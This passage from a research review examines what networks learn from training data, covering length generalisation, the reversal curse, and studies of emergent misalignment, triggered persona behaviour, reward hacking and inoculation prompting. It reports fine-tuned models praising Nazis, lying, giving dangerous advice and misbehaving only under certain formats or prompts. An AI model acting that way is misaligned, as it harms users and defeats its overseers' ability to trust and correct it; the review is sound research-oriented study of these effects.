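The guarantee also doesn't specify how long is "long enough". Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no computable formula gives this length for C-RASP in general, even for programs with only two layers. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, show why this matters for predictions, using parity restricted to strings with at most k ones. For every fixed k, a C-RASP program can solve this task by listing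 the allowed totals, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalise, but they fail to do so even with k = 50.

Zetzsche and colleagues resolve the contradiction by estimating how many examples the learner needs. For a restricted version of C-RASP, they prove that this number is at most exponential in the size of the shortest program. The program for capped parity grows polynomially with k, so learning it may take a number of examples exponential in k. A program that only checks whether there are more than k ones is much shorter, and the number of examples needed to learn it grows far more slowly. In their experiments, transformers generalised much better on this second kind of rule. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) likewise concludes that full C-RASP is too broad for useful estimates, and instead derives estimates for transformers with fixed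 numerical precision.

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues published the most direct comparison of theories so far. They took seven theories of what transformers can do, worked out what each predicted for 19 tasks, and trained networks to test the predictions. No theory matched all the results. C-RASP did best on length generalisation, with 13 of 16 predictions correct. One of its errors concerned looking up an earlier symbol and reading what followed it. The version of C-RASP they tested can't express this efficiently, but some transformers learned it and generalised.

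Even a theory with a perfect record on this test would be of limited help in predicting the result of a single training run, because Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. They tried 27 configurations for each task and ran each one five times. On one task, which involved matching brackets nested to any depth, only one run succeeded. No single way of encoding positions worked for every task.

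Large language models can fail on rules that small transformers learn well, such as "majority". In the same study, five of these models failed on it for strings of 128 bits when step-by-step reasoning was switched off. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved most of the tasks at every length tested, including parity but not binary addition.

### Facts learned in one direction

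If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. People would generally see these as the same fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained on a statement in one order did not learn it in the reverse order.

"The Reversal Curse" describes an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3 models on sentences about invented celebrities, who could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. Some facts always gave the name first and others always gave the description first, each in 30 different wordings. For facts that gave the description first, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts that gave the name first, it supplied the exact description from the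 name 50% of the time, but never the name from the description. When given one of these descriptions, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data.

Berglund and colleagues tried other models and training settings, enlarged the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, and included other facts in both orders so that the models might pick up the pattern. None of this helped. In a related experiment, they trained Llama models on instructions about how to answer certain questions. The models followed more than 80% of the instructions when the question came before the answer, and fewer than 7% when it came after.

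They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the name of one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

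The models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the input. The problem comes from how training on the sentence changes the weights. The models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that starts with a name trains them to predict what follows the name. It doesn't train them to predict the name from the description.

Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text. On one reversed task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama was never right. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved the models' results on reversed questions. Golovneva and colleagues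 explain that ordinary training on the whole internet doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so many will not appear in both orders.

Someone forecasting the effect of training a model on "A is B" will probably think of two outcomes, that the model learns the fact or that it doesn't. They may not think of the actual outcome, that the model learns to go from A to B but not from B to A.

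Mayne and colleagues (2026) describe another such failure, *negation neglect*. A model trained on documents that present a claim and say it is false may treat the claim as true. For a human reader, the denial is the point of such a document. A developer who adds warnings to false statements in training data therefore can't assume the model will learn what a reader would.

### Arithmetic by trigonometry

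A network can also learn the rule that a person expects but compute it in a way that the person would never have guessed. The best-known case is *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. We add hours on a clock this way, with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

Most people would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is too large. Researchers who examined small transformers trained on modular addition found that they used angles instead. Such a network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/p, where k is a whole number. In the clock example with k = 1, nine becomes 270 degrees and five becomes 150 degrees. Multiplying the cosines and sines together gives those of the combined angle, through the identity

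cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar one for the sine. Here the combined angle is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The wrap-around that a person handles by subtracting 12 comes for free, because angles repeat after a full turn. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

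With one value of k, the scores of neighbouring answers can be very close. If p = 100 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. With k = 37, the same wrong answer scores about −0.68. The network adds the scores for several values of k, and only the correct answer scores high for all of them.

Someone who predicted that the network would learn modular addition would have been right about the function, even if they expected it to carry and subtract. That method and the network's give the same answers for all 144 pairs of numbers when p = 12. In the copying task, the method can affect the output. Looking up the previous occurrence of a symbol and tracking position give identical copies when every symbol is different, but they can give different ones when a symbol repeats. If the training data contains no repeats, a forecaster can't predict what the network will do with "a b a a b"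 without knowing which method it learned.

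## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

A language model learns from so much text that it can imitate a lawyer, a pirate or a teenager before any fine-tuning. Such abilities add to the candidate rules, because one of them may fit the fine-tuning examples as well as the rule the developer has in mind.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for help with Python code. In every example, the assistant wrote code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published a version of the work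 in 2026.

Their main test used eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck and what single wish the model would want fulfilled. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers had picked these eight because they produced interesting behaviour, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. But the rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks from training.

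At least two rules fit the training examples perfectly: "write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm the user whenever possible". They lead to the same behaviour on every coding request but to different behaviour on almost everything else. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The second rule is at least as short as the first, so the most likely reason for their surprise is that most of them never considered it.

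### The same code for a security class

Fine-tuning on almost any data can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so Betley and colleagues made two control datasets to show that the flawed code was responsible.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary help with code | Insecure code, without a warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same as above | Secure code | No |
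| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The educational dataset is the more informative control. Its answers are the same as in the insecure dataset, so a forecaster who looked only at the answers would have predicted the same result for both. Betley and colleagues suggested that the results differ because the answers imply different things about the assistant's intentions. When a teacher asks for vulnerable code, supplying it doesn't imply that the assistant means harm.

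Dubiński and colleagues later repeated this control with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and found that some misalignment remained. The models trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions as normally worded, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers surrounded each question with text about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same text. GPT-4o showed no such clear effect, with a rate of 0.3%. A stated purpose therefore removes most of the misalignment, but some models still show a little on prompts that resemble the training data.

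### Bird names and a biography

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also produce surprising results. In further experiments from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then also gave the number of states in the United States as 38, which was last correct in 1889. They called this *weird generalization*.

Another of their datasets had 90 questions about personal details, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, the assistant named Wagner as its favourite composer. Each question included an instruction to answer in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed these questions with 3,000 ordinary examples without it. After training, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt contained the format instruction, it tended to answer as Hitler and gave misaligned answers on other subjects too.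 In a replication by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained this way gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time in that format.

Description length makes this result less surprising. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer is one of 64 plausible ones, so specifying it takes six bits. Listing all 90 answers separately then takes 540 bits, whereas picking out one person among a million well-known people takes about 20. "Answer as this person would" is therefore a much shorter rule, but only for a model that has already learned the person's biography. For a network with random weights, the rule would have to include the biography, so it would no longer be shorter.

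A person who recognised the biography would rank the rules in the same order. But the biography is hard to recognise, since a fondness for Wagner fits millions of people and a developer who checked a few of the 3,090 examples would probably see nothing unusual. The developer's forecast would then fail because the right rule was missing from their list.

### The persona account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for all of these results. To predict the next words of a story or a forum discussion, a model must keep track of who is speaking and what that person is like. Pretraining therefore teaches it to portray many characters, or *personas*. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. According to this account, fine-tuning on an answer makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would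 give that answer. Someone who secretly adds security flaws to another person's program is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century.

We can express the idea with the same Bayesian reasoning that applied to random networks. If the examples are independent, then after n of them

odds of "malicious" against "well-meaning" = odds before × (p₁/p₂)ⁿ

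Here p₁ is the probability that a malicious character gives the training answer, and p₂ is the probability that a well-meaning one does. Suppose a malicious character would write insecure code half the time, and a well-meaning one would do so by accident 1% of the time. Each example multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by 50. Even if those odds start at one to a billion, they reach about 16 to 1 after six examples. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters will probably supply it, so p₁/p₂ is close to 1 and the odds barely change. These numbers are invented, but they show why changing the request can matter so much.

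The calculation does not yet explain why the misalignment is broad. A character who sabotages code but is otherwise kind would also write insecure code half the time, so the examples cannot distinguish this character from a generally malicious one. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the odds between the two unchanged. If pretraining has made the generally malicious character a thousand times as likely as the code-only saboteur, the saboteur takes about ten more bits to describe. Relative to the pretrained model, a complete change of character can therefore take fewer bits to describe than a change confined to code.

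Some evidence suggests that the broad change really is easier to make. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and has a lower loss. Marks and colleagues also cite research by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger in the emergently misaligned models. Misaligned behaviour increased when they amplified this pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. The same pattern is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

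### What the account would have to predict

If the persona account is right, one could say that the rule of thumb survives. The model did learn the simplest rule, as long as simplicity is measured relative to the pretrained model rather than from scratch. This position is reasonable because description length depends on the language, and a pretrained model is like a language with a short word for "villain" and no word for "villain in Python only". The invariance theorem doesn't help here, since an interpreter for this language would have to contain much of what the model learned from its text, and would be so long that almost any two rules could swap places in the ranking.

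The same flexibility makes the claim hard to test. After an experiment, someone can nearly always think of a character who would behave as the model did and call that character simple. An incompetent programmer also writes insecure code, and pretraining text probably contains far more incompetent programmers than malicious ones. If the fine-tuned model had become careless about facts instead, the persona account would have explained that equally well. Marks and colleagues themselves mention several characters that could fit data such as incorrect medical answers, including a malicious assistant and a sarcastic one.

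Another dataset can be interpreted in very different ways. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe fine-tuning a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also made the model misaligned, while fine-tuning on popular tastes did not. They propose that the model "perceives" malign intent in the examples. That may be correct, but few readers would call the speaker malicious, so a forecaster who judged the speaker as a person would not have predicted the misalignment.

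Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that no human character would show, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They attribute this to the model's limited ability to portray the character. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but it adds another way to reconcile the account with results that do not fit. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

The account would give a forecast only if it were applied before fine-tuning. A forecaster would have to list the possible characters, estimate from the pretrained model how likely each one is and how well it explains the examples, and then write down how the fine-tuned model will answer specific out-of-distribution questions. The forecaster would also have to state when the character will not change. Marks and colleagues come close to this in one case. They predict that training an assistant to claim it doesn't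 know its instructions, when it has been told to keep them secret, will make it more likely to lie in general, and that training it to reply "I can't say" will not.

### Measurements before fine-tuning

Some researchers have looked for quantities that they can measure in the original model and that predict where misalignment will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the numbers that a model computes internally when it reads a prompt. They averaged these over all the training prompts to get a central point μ. For a new prompt with internal numbers a, the distance from the training data is

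1 − cos(a, μ)

This is 0 when a and μ point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge.

They then fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion weights on four harmful datasets and tested them on 822 prompts from real users, chosen because another model could answer them harmfully when told to be evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the prompts closest to the training data received the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with close to zero before fine-tuning. The researchers calculated these figures from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well. But the correlation appeared across many layers.

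The measure predicts where misalignment will spread if fine-tuning causes it, but not whether fine-tuning will cause it, because the measure depends only on the training prompts. Betley's secure and insecure datasets have the same prompts, so a test question is equally far from both, but only the insecure dataset makes a model misaligned. To predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment, someone still has to judge what a model will learn from the answers.

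Li and colleagues argue that their results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives the assistant an evil persona. If it did, the format of the examples should matter little, but it mattered a lot. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and made similar changes to other datasets, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Different harmful datasets also changed the models in different ways, which would not happen if they all produced the same persona. The researchers extracted the internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This raised the medical model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the direction extracted from the medical model itself lowered the rate to 1.3%.

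Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that had been instructed to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, harmfulness again fell with distance. In the instructed models, the average correlation between harmfulness and distance was only −0.08, and they conclude that the two kinds of model are fundamentally different. But that average covers four models with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one of them distance mattered about as much under the instruction as after fine-tuning. A defender of the persona account can also reply that fine-tuning may select a character who is malicious mainly in certain situations. That fits the results better, but it loses much of the simplicity that made the account attractive.

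Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which examines the training process, the original model and the data in turn. In most cases, misalignment increased steadily as the model fitted its training data better. They then tried several schedules for changing the size of the training steps, looking for one that would teach the model to give risky financial advice without making it broadly misaligned. No run was clearly better aligned than another that fitted the data equally well. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, but the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and the schedules may all have led to the same kind of solution.

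The original model's internal response to each test prompt helped predict how harmful the answer would be after fine-tuning, accounting for 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts. The original model cannot be the whole explanation, because different training datasets produced different patterns of answers. The model's internal responses to training prompts and to test prompts also shifted in similar directions during fine-tuning.

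Zhang and colleagues also built two datasets from chemistry questions that people had posted online, one with the most upvoted answers and the other with the most downvoted. Training on the downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but training on the upvoted ones also caused some. Since a popular answer to a chemistry question is poor evidence of a malicious character, part of the effect may instead come from forgetting, in which new training overwrites some of the earlier safety training regardless of what the new examples contain.

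### How broad the misalignment is

Schreiber and Goldstein separated emergent misalignment from forgetting by counting only the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. They had GPT-4o and 12 open models complete 240 unfinished sentences. Given a sentence about being betrayed by someone trusted, a model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

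GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, only two did so in both training runs, with 235 and 671 billion weights. Three others did so in one of the two runs. Insecure code therefore leaves many models unaffected, and larger models seem more prone to the effect. Other datasets affect a wider range of models. Turner and colleagues produced the effect in smaller models with text datasets of bad advice, and most of the models that Li and colleagues used had far fewer than 200 billion weights. A claim about how common emergent misalignment is therefore needs to specify the data as well as the model.

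Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. The researchers conclude that the misalignment results from overtraining. This order seems to count against the persona account, since one might expect the change of character to come first if it were the smaller step. But a checkpoint counted as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, so a small change may already have begun. Task learning and misalignment were also harder to separate for medical data, where the training examples are closer in content to the harmful answers. That may be why Zhang and colleagues, who worked mostly with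 bad advice, saw misalignment increase steadily instead of appearing late.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the training data, including response length.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions can be misleading. When they replaced 10% of the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But the rate was 25% when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to answer in the form of a Python string. The ordinary conversations had ruled out "always be malicious", so the model learned something like "be malicious when the task looks like code".

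They saw the same pattern with recipes. In one dataset, a fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the others were harmless. After being fine-tuned on this dataset, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. The narrow rule "poison the fish recipes" is easy to state and fits all the training data. The model learned something broader, since it gave misaligned answers to a user who hadn't asked for a recipe, but its misbehaviour was still linked to the sea. It would therefore have been wrong to predict either "the assistant is a villain" or "the assistant writes bad fish recipes".

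### Asking for the bad behaviour

If the persona account is right, developers should be able to change what a model learns from the same training answers by changing what those answers imply about the assistant. The educational dataset did this by giving each request an innocent purpose. *Inoculation prompting* does it more simply, by adding an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. The developer removes the instruction before people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

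Two groups introduced inoculation at the same time. Tan and colleagues began with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model also used Spanish and capitals when answering other kinds of question. Adding one sentence to every training prompt changed which of the two habits carried over. When the sentence was "You always speak in Spanish", the model, tested without it, answered in English but still often in capitals. When the sentence was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

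They next tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, the unpopular tastes, and *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The instruction greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. Even without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviour from training, such as writing insecure code. A model can therefore learn the narrow rule without the broad one, so when models do learn the broad rule, it is not simply because they are unable to learn the narrow one.

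Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea in four other settings. One involved a shortcut of the kind described earlier. Restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience always had high ratings in the training data, and the researchers reversed this pattern for the test. Telling the model during training to give such reviews a higher rating made it rely on the shortcut much less afterwards, and the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse. In another setting, every training example was a program that cheated, written only to pass a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still wrote correct programs more often after this training than before it.

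Developers using this method can also try to predict, before training, which instructions will work best. Wichers and colleagues proposed that an instruction will work better the more strongly it elicits the bad behaviour from the original model. Across instructions, the strength of elicitation correlated with the results after fine-tuning at 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for rude replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for cheating on programs and for agreeing with a user's wrong answers. In a fifth case, none of the instructions elicited any cheating from the original model, so the measure could not rank them, although some worked well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that instructions meant to elicit misalignment often fail to, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests.

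A person's reading of the instructions would have been a less reliable guide. Most people would take "Behave as if the above solution is correct" and "Respond as if the above solution is correct" to mean the same thing, but the first made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers, and the second was much less effective.

### Why inoculation works

Tan and colleagues explain the effect through surprise. Training changes a model more when the model gave the correct output a low probability. An answer with a probability of 1% takes −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6 bits to encode, and training pushes strongly to reduce this number. If an instruction raises the probability to 50%, the answer takes 1 bit, so there is much less left to learn and less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

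They tested this by teaching a model a made-up association, that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association could then inoculate the model against the trait, but the same prompt had no such effect on a model that had not learned the association. The effect of a prompt therefore depends on what it leads the particular model to expect, and someone who reads only the prompt cannot know that.

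This explanation doesn't assume a bad persona, and it applies to training on Spanish as well as to training on sabotage. The persona account is compatible with it but also claims that the model's expectations take the form of characters. In the online discussion *Inoculation prompting*, someone who worked on the project says the original theory was that the prompt kept the model obedient by making the instructions match the behaviour. They now think the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so fitting the data doesn't require strengthening the bad persona.

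### Whether the behaviour is only tied to the prompt

Another possible explanation is that the model learns to behave badly only when the instruction is present, because every training example contains the instruction and no test question does. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this *conditionalisation*. They found that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can also stop a trait from carrying over to prompts without it, even if the fixed prompt does not describe the trait. Wanted traits can also fail to carry over. The paper reports that varying the wording of the instruction during training sometimes restores the wanted traits, but often makes inoculation much worse at suppressing the unwanted ones. It also says that the size of the effect depends strongly on the experiment and that the researchers could not determine it exactly.

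Conditionalisation alone does not explain all the results. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt that closely resembled a successful one but left out the statement that the code often contains errors. Like the successful prompt, it stayed the same throughout training and was absent from the test, yet it did not prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did a meaningless string. Models trained with a successful prompt also still wrote insecure code without it, which suggests that another mechanism is involved, since a model that had merely tied what it learned to the prompt should have stopped doing so. This second argument is weaker, because the training data demonstrates insecure code directly, while the misalignment is only a side effect and may be easier to lose.

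If some of the behaviour is tied to the prompt, similar prompts should bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for insecure code. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the original model and models trained on secure code did not. The effect was weaker, but still present, in experiments closer to how companies train their models. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. In a different model, including written-out reasoning in the training data also reduced the rate. The effect matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in training its Claude models. Its researchers reported a 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment,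 measured without the inoculation prompt.

The clearest case used the 90 biographical answers. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of ten runs, the models hardly ever identified as Hitler without a system prompt, even in the special format. With the training instruction restored, they did so almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also made some of the models identify as Hitler, up to 90% of the time in the worst case. So did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", even though it forbids what the training instruction asked for.

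A forecaster would have predicted this result better by looking at which words the prompts share than by thinking of the assistant as a character who understands instructions. Such a character would be expected not to answer as Hitler when given that last prompt. But shared wording does not always predict the result either. When the researchers inoculated with a different instruction, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, the Hitler persona returned only with prompts very close to the original.

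## Cues in the training data that people overlook

A developer who wants to know what a dataset will teach a model usually reads part of it and thinks about what it means. But training fits the model to everything in the text, including its length, layout and choice of words. Any of these can predict the desired output as well as the meaning does, just as water in the background of a photo can predict the label "duck". A developer who reads only for meaning will miss the rules a model could learn from these cues.

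### Questions about inventions

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant through *post-training*, which usually combines many datasets made for different purposes. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when each dataset has accidental patterns of format and wording. They traced these patterns mainly in Tülu 3, because its developer, the research institute Ai2, has published all of the model's training data.

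One of Tülu 3's datasets has about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. Around 250 of them are questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers explaining that he didn't. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the trained model may deny that too, although he did invent it. At least two rules fit the 250 examples: "deny false claims about inventions" and "deny the premise of any question of the form 'When did X invent Y?'". The second rule doesn't require knowing who invented what. Most forecasters would probably accept it as simple once they heard it, so they miss it because they haven't thought of it.

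To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues either removed some of the false questions from the training data or added true ones with correct answers. Models trained on either version denied fewer true inventions.

Wording can have a similar effect. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model sometimes answers a question about language with code if the question uses formal words like "elucidate".

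Another case involves LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. In one of the maths datasets, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX and 65% of the answers use a Python library called sympy. In the other maths datasets, only 0.07% of the questions contain LaTeX. Tülu 3 has no way to run Python, so it invents the library's output. Adding LaTeX to maths questions without changing their content made the model use sympy 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. Later reinforcement learning on maths problems did not remove the habit.

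The researchers found these causes by working backwards from bad answers. They first had a language model describe each training question in ten short phrases, and each training answer in another ten. For a given bad answer, they then found the 1,000 closest descriptions among the training answers and counted which features the corresponding questions shared. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from questions in formal, elaborate language.

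This method needs a bad answer to start from, so it explains failures after training. A forecaster would instead have to list the features of the questions and check which answers go with each. Counting words by dataset would have flagged "elucidate" before training. But a large dataset contains many correlations, and a model may not learn all of them. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such correlations and found that stronger ones often, but not always, made models worse. Counting can therefore add rules to a forecaster's list, but it doesn't show which of them the model will learn.

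Some cues are hard to describe even when the behaviour is obvious. If someone asks Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 13. Murray and colleagues tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each.

| Question | Answers that said "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5 equal 7? | 100% |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
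| Is 2+5.0=7? | 5% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |

They found no clear pattern in the syntax or formatting. They also could not trace the behaviour to particular examples, as they had for Tülu 3, because they lacked access to the training data.

### Answers of different lengths

A cue can also mislead researchers about what their own experiment shows. *An Emergent Mirage* examined how easily emergent misalignment can be reversed. A model with 14 billion weights was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model broadly misaligned. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. A small amount of safe data appeared both to reverse the misalignment and to prevent it from returning.

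The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they adjusted the safe answers to a similar length, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They concluded that the difference in length largely explained the apparent rapid realignment. The study used only one model and does not show how length had this effect.

The two sets of advice answered the same 6,000 questions, so anyone comparing them by topic would have thought them well matched. Comparing their average lengths before training would have taken a minute.

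### Confident wording

The examples that cause emergent misalignment also differ from good advice in tone. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the words that matter most in a dataset of bad medical advice. They scored each *token*, which is a word or part of a word, by how much more likely it became after fine-tuning:

score = log p(token, fine-tuned model) − log p(token, original model)

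The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. In a Llama model, the highest-scoring tokens included few medical terms and many words that express certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe".

They next fine-tuned a smaller model on the same text, but excluded the highest-scoring 40% of tokens from the training objective. These tokens remained in the context, but the model was not trained to produce them. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 8.6% to 0.4%, whereas excluding a random 40% reduced it only to 8.0%. A Qwen model gave a similar result.

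Masud and Parvez suggest that misalignment may depend more on unjustified confidence than on the medical errors themselves. A person reading the data could notice this tone. But the evidence is preliminary, with one training run per condition, and the result may only reflect a loss of training signal. The highest-scoring tokens tend to be those to which the original model gave the lowest probability, so leaving them out removes much more of the signal than leaving out random tokens. The model trained without them was also much worse at predicting bad medical answers, with a perplexity of 12.5, compared with 6.3 after normal fine-tuning. In Qwen, the link to confident wording mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for the probability the original model gave each token.

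### Text that every conversation shares

Some training text is easy to miss because nobody wrote it for the dataset. Software wraps each message to a chat model in fixed text, including markers for the start and end of each turn and often a standard system prompt with the model's name. This text is the same in every training example and in most later conversations, so if fine-tuning ties a behaviour to it, the behaviour can appear in conversations on any subject.

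Zhao and colleagues proposed a "piggyback hypothesis" in 2026 to explain emergent misalignment. Masud and Parvez cite it as tracing the behaviour to the model's internal representations of its input. Later experiments suggest how the fixed text could carry a behaviour to unrelated prompts. As a transformer processes a prompt, it stores numbers for each token and uses them, through attention, when it processes later tokens. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) describes replacing an original model's stored numbers with those of a fine-tuned version, for more and more of the prompt. If the answers then resemble the fine-tuned model's, the replaced part carries the behaviour.

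The researchers tried this with several trained behaviours, including writing in lower case, writing in German, and misalignment caused by bad advice on sport or finance. The answers moved quickly towards the fine-tuned model's while the replacement was still in the system prompt, before it reached the user's question. The largest changes came at some of the turn markers and at the name "Qwen". Replacing the tokens just before the answer shifted it further, and by a large amount for traits such as misalignment. The most important positions had the same token in every training example.

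*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a related result for models trained to mention goblins. In a model that mentioned them only under a particular system prompt, restoring the original model's activations at the system prompt greatly reduced the behaviour, while restoring them at the marker before the assistant's answer had little effect. The paper suggests that this marker, which all conversations share, may carry a behaviour from one context to another.

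Anyone can print the fixed text and see that it never varies. That observation alone would not have predicted emergent misalignment, because harmless datasets have the same markers. But it helps explain how a learned behaviour spreads to unrelated prompts, and it is a reason to test a fine-tuned model both with and without the usual system prompt.

### Numbers from a model that loves cats

A person who checks for format, wording and length could find all of the cues so far. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*, in which the training data seems to contain no such cue. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the design and repeat it with their own data:

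1. A language model receives a system prompt such as "You love cats." This model is the *teacher*.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might write 654, 823, 571, 298 and so on.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a *student*, which starts as the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists.
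5. They ask the student 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal.

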